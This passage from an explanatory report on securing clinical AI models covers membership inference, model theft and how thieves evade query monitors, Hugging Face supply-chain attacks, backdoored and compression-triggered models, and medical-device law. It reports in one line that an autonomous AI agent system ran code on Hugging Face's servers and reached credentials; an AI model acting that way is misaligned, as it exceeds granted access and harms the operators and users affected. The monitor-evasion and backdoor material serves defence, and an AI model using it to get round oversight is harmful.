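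*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) showed that predicted labels alone are enough for membership inference in settings where such attacks already work. In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of queries to one per record. They trained their own models on similar data and used them to choose how much noise to add to each image. On a set of small everyday photographs, 96.2% of the records the attack flagged were members of the training set, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier label-only attack. The 96.2% figure is the attack's highest precision while still finding more than 1% of members, so the attack may miss most of them. Precision would also be lower if few of the candidates were members.

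#### Explanations can give the score back

Some services explain their answers, which can help a clinician spot a mistake. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) used such explanations for membership inference. One kind, LIME, approximates the model near a given record with a simple linear formula. Another kind, a counterfactual, shows a slightly changed record that would have received a different answer. Both help an attacker estimate how far the record is from the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes.

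For the linear classifier in the pneumonia example, the distance from an embedding to that boundary is:

|*w* · *h* + *b*| ÷ ‖*w*‖

The numerator is the size of the log-odds, and ‖*w*‖ is the same for every scan. Anyone who learns the distance therefore learns the confidence, up to a constant factor, even if the service hides it.

The attack's success rate reached 95% in the best case, with one query per record. The attacker first has to set a threshold using about 30 records whose membership they already know, though about 100 works best. Most membership attacks need far more data. An insider could easily find 30 people who are known to be in or out of a hospital's training data, but an outsider may struggle to.

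#### Inversion and theft

The most useful restriction against inversion is to return no embeddings. But a clinical service has to return some outputs, such as a warfarin dose, even though the dose helps an attacker infer the patient's genes. In document search tools, weak access controls and retrieving too many documents at once help attackers copy the collection, according to Aroua and colleagues.

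Returning only labels doesn't prevent model theft either, as the copied gallbladder-cancer model shows. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a label-only attack on everyday photographs in which the copy reached about 93% of the original's performance.

### How often a user may ask

Suppose a hospital limits each account to 200 scans a day. The table shows how long various attacks would take from one account.

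| Attack | Queries | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test using one query | 1 per patient | Less than a day |
| Older label-only membership test | About 6,000 per patient | 30 days |
| Preparing to invert an ECG encoder's embeddings | 1,000 | 5 days |
| Copying the X-ray report model CheXagent | 1,500 | 7.5 days |
| Copying the gallbladder-cancer model | 5,000 | 25 days |
| Copying an image model without any real images | 20 million | 274 years |

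The query limit does not prevent a membership test that needs only one query. Some tests use more queries, but still too few for the limit to stop them. For models trained on randomly altered images, Knolle and colleagues averaged the answers to 16 altered copies of each record. At 16 queries per patient, the account could still test 12 patients a day.

A rate limit slows theft. It rules out the last attack in the table (figure from Mei and colleagues), but the gallbladder theft fits within normal clinical use. A limit of 50 scans a day would make that theft take 100 days, but it would also stop the department from working. At the original limit, a thief with ten accounts would need only two and a half days.

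Goh and colleagues suggest limiting requests per IP address, mainly to keep the service from being overloaded. Computers in one hospital often share an IP address, so limiting requests per user would probably suit clinical services better.

### How monitoring looks for theft

Since theft can fit within ordinary limits, researchers have tried to recognise it from the queries themselves. They have tested four main signs.

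To find unusual images, Mei and colleagues' detector stores the embeddings of an account's last 16 or 32 queries and compares them with the model's training data. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, instead compare a batch of 1,500 text queries with past traffic, which can reveal a shift in the overall mix even if each query looks normal. They also tested an older method, CAP, which scores how widely the queries cover the range of possible inputs.

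The fourth sign is coordination between accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, searched real chatbot traffic for groups of accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction. The final test ran on 17 weeks of data that had not been used in the design.

| Method | Theft detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual images (Mei and colleagues) | 94–100% of theft queries | 5% of honest queries |
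| Coverage of the input space (CAP, tested by Liu and colleagues) | 21% | 1.9% |
| Shift in a batch of queries (Liu and colleagues) | 100% of batches if all queries are the thief's; 94% if a tenth are; 59% if a twentieth are | 0.3% of batches |
| Coordinated accounts (Khilar) | 86–100% of weeks for simple campaigns | About 2% of weeks |

None of these tests used medical images, though Liu and colleagues included medical questions. The false-alarm rates are also in different units. A department that sends 200 scans a day would trigger ten false alarms daily at a rate of 5% of queries, but only about one every seven years at a rate of 0.3% of batches.

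Mei and colleagues' system returns a random label when it detects signs of theft, which would be dangerous in a clinic. In their theft tests, they used a more lenient threshold that lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, and copies still did little better than guessing.

Coverage may be an especially poor sign of theft in a hospital, because a radiology department's normal work includes a wide range of patients and conditions.

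#### Hiding theft among ordinary queries

A thief could mix queries meant to steal a model's answers with legitimate ones. If one query in 20 were used for theft, collecting 5,000 answers would take 100,000 queries, or about 67 of Liu and colleagues' batches. If the detector had an independent 59% chance of catching each batch, it would almost certainly raise an alarm. But its failures weren't independent, because it missed thieves more often when their queries resembled ordinary ones, and such a thief might pass every check.

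A thief who works slowly can also corrupt the record of normal traffic that the detector relies on. When Liu and colleagues made theft queries 5% of that record, the detector falsely flagged 63% of honest batches and caught only 0.3% of batches containing 5% theft queries. Khilar also found that the most robust detector's success fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the thresholds. A vendor can reduce this risk by keeping an old, trusted sample of traffic for comparison.

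#### Linking the accounts

Khilar's results are also less encouraging for a large service than the table suggests. In the main tests, the thief controlled 14–50% of the accounts. When the thief controlled 2.5% or less, no detector achieved useful detection with a low false-alarm rate.

Vendors can also link accounts to one another by comparing prompts, payment details, devices and network addresses. Anthropic linked more than 3,500 accounts used in one campaign against it because they all sent the same fixed prompt. In Khilar's tests, a vendor that had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts could use their queries to find nearly all the rest, although these tests assumed that the vendor knew the campaign's size. Thieves try to hide such links. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the US agencies' September advisory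 describes proxy infrastructure and efforts to bypass providers' controls.

Medical vendors usually sell to a limited number of clinics and can check that each one exists, which makes it harder for an attacker to create thousands of false accounts. However, an attacker may need only one real account to steal a small medical model.

### A thief with genuine clinical images

In medicine, unlabelled scans are often public but expert labels are expensive, so a thief may already have suitable images and want the model for its labels. This undermines the assumption behind many image-based detectors that a thief lacks suitable images. *Model-Guardian* (2025), for example, assumes that thieves must generate synthetic images. Mei and colleagues argue that someone with enough images could train a comparable model without stealing one, but in medicine that person would still need the labels.

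Mei and colleagues simulated a thief who mixed 5,000 genuine images with many unsuitable ones. With the detector running, the thief's copy of the model was only 27% accurate. A copy trained on the answers to the genuine images alone reached 70%, compared with 94% for the original. A thief with genuine images would therefore do better to send only those, and there is no obvious reason the detector would flag them.

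A query monitor might notice that images come from a different hospital or scanner. Raj and colleagues say the public ultrasound videos used in their gallbladder attack differed from the victim model's training data. Nobody appears to have tested whether a monitor could detect that attack without also flagging a new hospital that uses different equipment.

Model theft would be hardest to detect if the thief were a company forwarding its customers' real requests. Such a company could offer clinics a cheap scan-reading service, send their scans to another vendor's model, and train its own model on the answers. This already happens with chatbots. According to an Anthropic report that Khilar cites, one operation forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days.

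Khilar gives a mathematical limit for such cases. Suppose that groups of honest users behave exactly like the thief's accounts in a share π of weeks. If the monitor's false-alarm rate is at most α, then:

detection rate ≤ α ÷ π

If similar honest groups appear in half of all weeks, a monitor that relies only on queries and has a 1% false-alarm rate can detect the thief at most 2% of the time. Khilar didn't simulate forwarding, and a forwarding company's accounts might differ from a clinic's in some detectable way. But when a test campaign drew on real users' queries and favoured the useful ones, the three main detectors caught it in at most 4% of weeks.

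In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small model's mathematics at most 42% as much as an obvious campaign did, because the thief had few queries that were both useful and natural. A company that forwards clinical scans wouldn't have this problem, since every scan is both useful and natural.

Legitimate testing can also set off theft alarms. In Khilar's study, the main detectors raised alarms about as often for accounts running a standard set of test questions as for theft. A hospital evaluating a model before buying it would produce similar traffic, so a person should review an alarm before the vendor blocks anyone.

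#### What logs can still do

Monitoring is unlikely to catch a single-query membership test, because the attacker submits a genuine record once, as a clinician would. Methods that need comparison records can be just as hard to detect. In their attack on public models, Knolle and colleagues compared each record with 500 others from the same set of targets, which would hide the extra queries in a real attack.

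A log can still help investigators afterwards. If a hospital learns that someone stole a set of scans, it can check whether any account submitted them. But a log that stores whole scans needs the same protection as any other collection of patient records. Temporary data also needs protection. Aroua and colleagues warn that if staff copy a language model's working memory while fixing a fault, they can expose entire consultations.

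### Who can read the weight file

An attacker who copies the weights avoids rate limits, hidden scores and query logs. Knolle and colleagues consider attacks that use the weights a larger threat than the ones they tested. Goh and colleagues recommend access controls, secure storage and audit logs for weights, source code and system settings.

Monitoring for large file transfers may not detect theft of the hospital's pneumonia classifier. Its 769 numbers, at four bytes each, take up about 3 kilobytes, less than many emails.

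If the model runs on a cloud company's computers, the hospital can use a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor. The enclave keeps data encrypted in memory except during processing, so even an intruder who controls the operating system shouldn't be able to read it. Aroua and colleagues recommend enclaves mainly to protect patient data from cloud administrators. An enclave doesn't prevent attacks through ordinary queries, because the model still answers those queries.

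Hospitals should also delete or protect the intermediate versions of a model that training leaves behind, but they shouldn't count on this secrecy to make up for a weak privacy budget. The usual calculations for differential privacy assume that an attacker can see every intermediate version. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier tests came close to the theoretical limit even when only the final model was available, so hiding the intermediate versions may not make the real protection much stronger than the stated ε.

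### When the weights are already public

Access control can't protect a checkpoint that anyone can download. The university in the pneumonia example doesn't know who is testing its encoder for traces of patients, can't limit the number of tests and can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models in this way.

The hospital that adapts the encoder can restrict access to its own classifier, but not to the public base model. Its login page doesn't protect the university's patients, because an attacker can use the original file directly. The public base also weakens the controls on the hospital's classifier, because an attacker who has the base needs only 769 exact scores to copy the classifier and could collect them in four days at 200 queries a day.

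#### The case for open weights

Open weights also protect patients' privacy, because a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to send scans or notes to a vendor. If the hospital uses a vendor's service instead, that privacy also depends on the vendor's logs, staff and security.

Outside researchers can also inspect an open model to measure how much it reveals about the patients in its training data and to search its weights for a backdoor. Customers of a closed service largely have to trust the vendor's own tests. Inspection can still miss a backdoor, as several scanners did with the dormant one described earlier. Open repositories also give attackers a place to post altered copies.

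For a hospital choosing a model, privacy favours local hosting because current patients' scans stay on site. Downloading a public encoder adds little risk for the patients whose data trained it, since attackers can already obtain the encoder. The hospital can then restrict access to its own adapted version.

Before publishing an encoder, a university has a much stronger case for restricting the weights if it trained the encoder only on patients from an HIV clinic than if it used everyone who had a chest X-ray. The university could run the model as a service, but hospitals would then have to send it their scans. It could also license the weights to approved hospitals, which would keep scans local but leave the university relying on every licensee to protect the weights.

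## Checking provenance, tracking versions and monitoring outputs

A hospital can check which model file it installs, record where the file came from and monitor how the finished system behaves. Most of these checks detect changes but can't show that the original was sound, because a backdoor planted during the university's own training would be part of the genuine file. Backdoor scanners add only weak evidence that a model is safe, since several missed the dormant backdoor described earlier.

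### Finding the genuine publisher

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, and upload files. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warns that attackers can register names similar to those of well-known organisations and post compromised models under them. Following a link from the organisation's website is safer than searching the repository.

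A model's popularity is poor evidence that it is genuine. In May 2026, someone posted a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face with almost the same description as the real one. It became the top trending repository, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). HiddenLayer, a security company, says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit two auto-generated patterns. Running the script in the repository's instructions installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

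A familiar account name doesn't prove who uploaded a model, because the name may have a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again. In their invented example, a company called DentalAI has a popular model for finding cavities. Another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so dental software keeps working. An attacker then registers the old name and uploads a different model, and the dental software starts downloading the attacker's model instead.

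Saraf and Balassiano showed that this worked on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both listed models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one abandoned name from each list, uploaded their own model and gained access to the environment that ran it. The green check mark on Google's listings meant only that the model could run on Vertex AI. Google now scans daily for models with missing owners. The researchers also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

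An intruder can also post an altered model from a genuine account. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in December 2023 the company Lasso Security found exposed access tokens for more than 600 accounts, including some at Google, Meta and Microsoft.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single model weight changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

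If the hospital's hash matches the university's, the hospital has exactly the file that the university hashed. But if the file and the hash come from the same web page, an intruder could have replaced both, so the hospital should get the hash from somewhere else, such as the university's paper.

A digital signature links the file to its publisher. The university signs the hash with a secret key, and the hospital checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. It doesn't rule out a stolen key, or a dishonest technician who poisoned the training data before the university signed the model.

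A hash that the hospital recorded earlier can also help if someone breaks into the repository. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers. The system reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed that its models were involved.

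Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove the intruder couldn't write one. A hospital that has a hash of its encoder from before the breach could download the encoder again and compare the new copy's hash with the old one.

### Files that can run code

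A weight file should contain only numbers, but a file saved in pickle, a widely used Python format, also contains instructions for rebuilding an object. A computer follows those instructions when it loads the file, including any commands an attacker has added.

In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanner missed them because it couldn't properly process broken files. But the loading software followed the instructions in each file one at a time, so it ran the attacker's code before it reached the broken part. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and improved its scanner. Screenshots suggest the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*.

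The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Converting a model to safetensors removes code hidden in a pickle file, but it keeps the weights, so any backdoor in them remains.

A repository can also contain dangerous files alongside a safe weight file. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face software library, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard against custom code. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model with a configuration file that pointed to a password stealer. If the user had allowed custom code, the stealer ran before the software read any weights. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that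 JFrog found no real victims.

A hospital should accept custom code only after someone has reviewed it, and should first open a new model on an isolated computer that holds no patient data.

These attackers used ordinary malicious software to steal passwords or control computers. The reports show that criminals already use model repositories to reach victims. None describes a medical model with weights altered to give wrong diagnoses, so the reports are not evidence that poisoned clinical models are in circulation.

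### A bill of materials

A bill of materials lists a system's components and their origins. For the pneumonia system, it might contain the following:

| Component | What the hospital records |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Publisher, version, hash, download date and any earlier model it came from |
| Encoder's training data | Source hospitals, years, number of patients and any differential privacy guarantee, including ε |
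| Local classifier | Hash, training date and the hash of the encoder it uses |
| Local training data | Source systems, dates and who labelled the scans |
| Software | Versions of the code that prepares scans and runs the model |
| Approval | Test results, the person responsible and the dates of use |

Goh and colleagues compare this kind of record to the disclosures drug makers must make about where their ingredients come from. In their proposed workflow, a hospital's IT security staff verify a language model's origin and backdoor tests, while a clinical committee oversees the evaluation of its medical performance. They recommend escalating a model that fails instead of simply rejecting it, because failing after passing the earlier checks may be a sign of a sophisticated attack.

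The document doesn't prove that a supplier's statements are true. If the supplier names the wrong base model, the hospital will copy the mistake into its own records. But accurate records can show that two apparently unrelated products depend on the same encoder.

### Pinning, retesting and going back

Software that requests a model by name usually gets the latest version. Pinning means requesting a specific saved state of the repository instead. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning and, for sensitive systems, also keeping a scanned copy in storage that the organisation controls. That copy remains available if the publisher deletes the original or loses their account.

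Pinning a model to a fixed version can block a malicious update, but it doesn't make the original file safe. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security company malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads. Two of them contained a remote-control program that stayed inactive until an update on 26 November 2026 made the models begin every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. Anyone who had pinned the earlier version had the program but not the command.

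Pinning also blocks improvements, so a hospital still has to update occasionally. It can run the old and new versions on the same scans before switching. New weights, a retrained classifier, a different prompt or new image-processing code should all trigger a retest. Compression should too, because an attacker can train a language model that seems harmless when tested at full precision but misbehaves once someone compresses it.

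If an update causes problems, the hospital can return to the last approved version, provided it has kept the matching software. This removes faults introduced by the update, such as a batch of wrongly labelled scans in the latest training data, but not those inherited from a poisoned pre-trained model that both versions share. With linear probing, every version of the pneumonia system may contain an identical encoder, so going back changes only the classifier's 769 numbers. The hospital would then need a fallback built on an unrelated pre-trained model, or radiologists would have to read the scans without AI.

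When a hospital retires a model, copies may remain in backups and on researchers' computers, and embeddings may remain in a search index. The hospital should delete what it no longer needs but keep the records and perhaps one restricted copy of the model, because someone may discover a flaw years after the model's last use.

### Models that change on a vendor's server

A hospital can't compute the hash of a model that runs on a vendor's server. The vendor could replace the weights, rewrite the standing instructions or adjust a filter without changing the product's name. Clinicians might notice only when the model's summaries start leaving out something they used to include.

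Some vendors offer dated versions of their models, such as the GPT-4.1 version of 14 April 2025. Requesting a dated version is the nearest equivalent to pinning, but the hospital has to trust that the vendor hasn't changed the model served under that date. A contract can require notice of changes, and the hospital can check for unannounced changes by testing the service regularly.

### Monitoring what the system produces

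The simplest test is to store a fixed set of cases and run them again every week. An unchanged image model should give the same scores apart from tiny rounding differences. Language models can vary their answers from run to run, so the hospital would need to repeat each case several times. If an update changes the model's answers to a share *q* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test cases reveal it is:

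1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 300 cases, the hospital has a 95% chance of noticing an update that changes 1% of answers. But like any clean test set, the fixed cases won't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start.

Drift statistics compare the model's current outputs with those from an earlier period. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts the outputs into groups and calculates:

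Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If the share of scans flagged as pneumonia rises from 20% to 35%, the population stability index is 0.115. A common rule of thumb is to investigate anything above 0.1. The calculation doesn't need confirmed diagnoses, so a hospital can run it every day. However, a bad flu season could produce the same result as a faulty update.

#### A trigger in one scan out of 10,000

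Error rates measure harm more directly, but someone has to establish the correct diagnoses first. Suppose the pneumonia model is normally wrong on 9% of scans. The table compares 10,000 scans in three cases: there is no backdoor, one scan from a patient with pneumonia triggers a backdoor, or a backdoor makes the model miss pneumonia throughout a group of 200 patients, 40 of whom have it.

| | No backdoor | One triggered scan | Backdoor affecting one group |
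|---|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 900 | About 901 | About 936 |
| Overall error rate | 9.00% | 9.01% | 9.36% |
| Pneumonia missed in the small group | About 4 of 40 | About 4 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The margin of error for the overall rate is about 0.56 percentage points, so neither backdoor would stand out. To detect a change of 0.01 points, the hospital would need about 31 million scans, which would take about 430 years at 200 scans a day.

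Comparing error rates across patient groups would expose the second backdoor but not the single triggered scan, which looks like an ordinary mistake. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a hospital tests 100 groups and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it should expect about five alarms even when nothing is wrong.

### Disagreement between models

A second model can draw attention to a possible error before anyone confirms the diagnosis. If a backdoored model labels a scan containing the trigger as healthy but an unrelated model flags pneumonia, a radiologist can take another look.

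Abtahi proposes using a framework called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity) to detect poisoning. It runs several models and keeps their minority answers instead of merging everything into one result. A hospital would compare models from different vendors to detect poisoning at a supplier, and compare the current model with earlier versions to detect poisoning during retraining.

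The hospital would first measure how often the models normally disagree. Staff would then look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreements for one patient group or a cluster of them about one type of decision. Abtahi suggests that looking for these patterns would take less work than investigating every disagreement.

This shortcut would probably miss a rare trigger. Abtahi notes that radiologists disagree on about 3–5% of cases even in expert panels. If two models disagreed on 4% of 10,000 scans, one triggered scan would raise disagreements from 400 to 401. To protect that patient, someone would have to review every disagreement, which means eight scans a day in a department that reads 200.

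The workload may be less manageable than eight reviews a day, because models may disagree much more often than expert radiologists do. Two models that are each right 91% of the time and make independent mistakes would disagree on 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or about 16%, of scans, which would mean about 33 reviews a day.

Abtahi describes all the proposed uses of MEDLEY as theoretical and unvalidated. Their computing costs, false-alarm rates and demands on staff are unknown. It is also unknown whether they could distinguish poisoning from difficult cases or ordinary drift. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (2025) tested a prototype on synthetic patient cases. For one case of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, the language models produced 58 alternative diagnoses, some of them implausible. The experiment showed that software could collect and organise many diagnoses, but it didn't test whether the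 software could detect poisoning.

The models also need different origins, because two vendors could build products on the same poisoned encoder, and both products might then label a scan containing the trigger as healthy. A hospital can check its bills of materials for shared origins before it relies on agreement between the models.

### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals have staff who can run attacks on their own models. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions for four tests. It had to write the code, run the tests and combine the results into a security score out of 100.

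The tests measured how well each model resisted small changes in the input and membership inference, how well its predicted probabilities matched real outcomes, and how far cases were from its decision boundary. The six clinical models predicted either breast cancer or death in intensive care. Each agent audited every model three times.

| Agent | Successful audits | Cost of 18 audits |
|---|---|---|
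| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

Five of GPT-4o's failed audits produced no report and one produced an empty file. In the seventh, the agent did all four tests correctly but combined the results wrongly, giving a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84. Both scores fall below 65, so the audited model would have been "not recommended" either way, but a 22-point error could have changed the verdict on a better model.

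The agents succeeded if they reproduced a known result by following detailed instructions. Their task did not include finding unknown flaws, and the study did not measure how often they would report a flaw that didn't exist, so it gives no false-alarm rate for real audits.

An audit can also be falsely reassuring even when it is done correctly. Two of the clinical models got full marks for resisting small input changes. They may have been robust, or the attack may have been ineffective because it chose its changes using a simpler stand-in model. The membership test reports average accuracy, which can hide a few highly exposed patients. The audit didn't cover poisoning or model theft, and the clinical models were much simpler than the neural networks that read scans.

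Agents could still make routine retesting faster. Claude took about 25 minutes to audit all six models, so a hospital could repeat a suitable set of tests after every update. Newer agents would probably make fewer mistakes, but people would still need to choose tests that cover the relevant attacks and check the results.

### A recall exercise

A hospital can find gaps in its records by rehearsing a recall. In this example, staff pretend that the university has announced a backdoor in version 2 of its encoder. A colleague times them as they find every system that uses that version. The systems and times below are invented.

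| System | What staff find | Time to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia classifier, linear probing | The bill of materials lists the encoder's hash | 5 minutes |
| Heart-size model, full fine-tuning | The file has a new hash, but the bill of materials names the original encoder | 5 minutes |
| Research search index | No record, but a search of the hospital's computers finds the encoder's hash | 1 day |
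| Tuberculosis model from an old trial, full fine-tuning | No record, and the file's hash no longer matches | 2 weeks, after staff find the developer |
| Lung-nodule detector from a vendor | The contract doesn't name the base model | 3 weeks, when the vendor replies |

Staff can find unchanged copies of the encoder by searching for its hash, even if nobody recorded those copies. Full fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so staff need a record that links the fine-tuned model to the original encoder.

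The hospital then has to stop using the affected systems. It can't return to the previous pneumonia classifier if that version uses the same encoder. It should also alert the vendor and may have a legal duty to report the problem. Other hospitals might have seen only one or two strange errors each, too few to suggest an attack.

Finally, staff have to identify the patients whose scans need another look. If every stored result includes the model version, they might find that the affected classifier processed 30,000 scans over 150 days. If one scan in 10,000 contains the trigger, about three of those scans would have it. Staff could run an unrelated model on the scans the classifier labelled healthy and ask radiologists to review the disagreements. If the records show only that the hospital has used "the pneumonia tool" for two years, staff would have to start with 146,000 scans.

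## What medical-device and privacy law requires

As of early December 2026, no US federal or EU device rule in force specifically requires makers of clinical AI to guard against poisoned data or backdoored base models. The US text that names these threats is still a draft, and the EU one won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. General duties on device safety, cybersecurity and patient privacy already apply.

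### The FDA's draft on AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Software that reads X-rays for signs of pneumonia meets that definition, but hospital administrative software doesn't. As a result, two products built on the same flawed language model could face very different scrutiny.

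In January 2025, the FDA published the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), which covers what manufacturers should submit when they ask to market an AI device. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the seven AI risks in the draft's cybersecurity section: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Membership inference isn't listed by name, though it could come under data leakage.

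The FDA hasn't finalised the draft, which its website still labels "Not for implementation". Finalising it was a second-tier goal for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. Even the final version will contain recommendations, which manufacturers can meet in other ways. Manufacturers would still be unwise to ignore the draft, because it shows what the agency's reviewers consider a risk.

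### Binding duties for connected devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, sets binding cybersecurity duties for manufacturers of "cyber devices". These devices contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer applying to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also release security updates, supply a software bill of materials and have processes that keep the device reasonably secure.

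The statute requires that list to cover commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. It doesn't mention model weights or training data. A manufacturer could therefore list every code library in a pneumonia detector without saying which hospitals' scans trained the encoder. The manufacturer must give the list to the FDA but doesn't have to give it to the hospital, so a hospital that wants the fuller record described earlier should ask for it in the contract.

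The FDA's current advice on these duties is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), a final but non-binding guidance issued on 3 February 2026. It recommends that manufacturers consider vulnerabilities inherited from third-party software and explain how a device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once. The guidance is aimed at network attacks, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor in a hospital. A poisoned encoder used in several products could also harm many patients, even if the affected devices were not connected to each other.

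#### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe certain changes in advance and how it will make and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency first issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it with the current version in August 2025.

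Such a plan could let the manufacturer retrain a pneumonia model every six months on new scans. The FDA would approve the retraining procedure before those scans exist, so it couldn't review them. If someone poisoned the scans to plant a backdoor in the model, the new version could still pass every accuracy test in the plan. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by including checks on the source of new data and a way to return to the previous version.

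A change of base model is harder to describe in advance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that manufacturers can't fully specify beforehand how updates to the underlying model, the prompts or the retrieved documents may change a generative system.

### HIPAA's Security Rule

The American health privacy law HIPAA binds most hospitals and insurers, and companies that handle patient data for them. Its Security Rule requires them to protect electronic patient records and assess the risks to them. A hospital that trains a model on patient records has to consider where those records could leak, even though the rule doesn't mention data poisoning or membership inference.

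In January 2025, the US health department proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule that would require measures such as multi-factor login and a written inventory of technology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long term action". The existing rule remains enforceable.

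In the proposal, the department also wrote that HIPAA already protects electronic patient data in AI training sets and prediction models that a regulated organisation maintains for its healthcare functions. So a hospital can't treat a model as exempt just because it is a file of weights. But HIPAA doesn't cover properly de-identified data, which is what much published medical AI is trained on. The membership attacks described earlier can still work on those models.

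### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment under the Medical Device Regulation.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on:

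- training data, which the Act calls data poisoning
- pre-trained components used in training, which it calls model poisoning
- inputs, through examples designed to make the model err
- confidentiality

The article also covers flaws in the model itself. Its mention of pre-trained components matters most for a hospital's supplier, who couldn't answer a complaint about a backdoored encoder by saying that someone else trained it. But "where appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the article doesn't specify which scanner to use or how much remaining risk is acceptable, so a supplier could run every reasonable test, miss a dormant backdoor and still have complied.

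#### Dates for medical devices

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says they will now apply from 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and assessment systems weren't ready.

Article 111(2) generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date until their design changes significantly. A pneumonia detector that went on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay in use for years without having to meet Article 15.

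#### The Medical Device Regulation

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and will continue to apply alongside the AI Act. It requires manufacturers to manage information-security risks when they develop software and to specify protections against unauthorised access. A regulator could argue that these duties include checking a downloaded encoder, although the regulation doesn't mention encoders.

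The AI Act lets manufacturers combine the two sets of paperwork, and one notified body can assess both, but this arrangement may change. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission can now limit the AI Act's application where a sector's own law has similar requirements. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a further proposal from December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework. If that becomes law, the protection against poisoned components will depend on whether the device rules include Article 15's wording or keep their more general language.

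### When a model is itself personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. Whether it applies to a model's weights depends on whether someone could extract such information from them.

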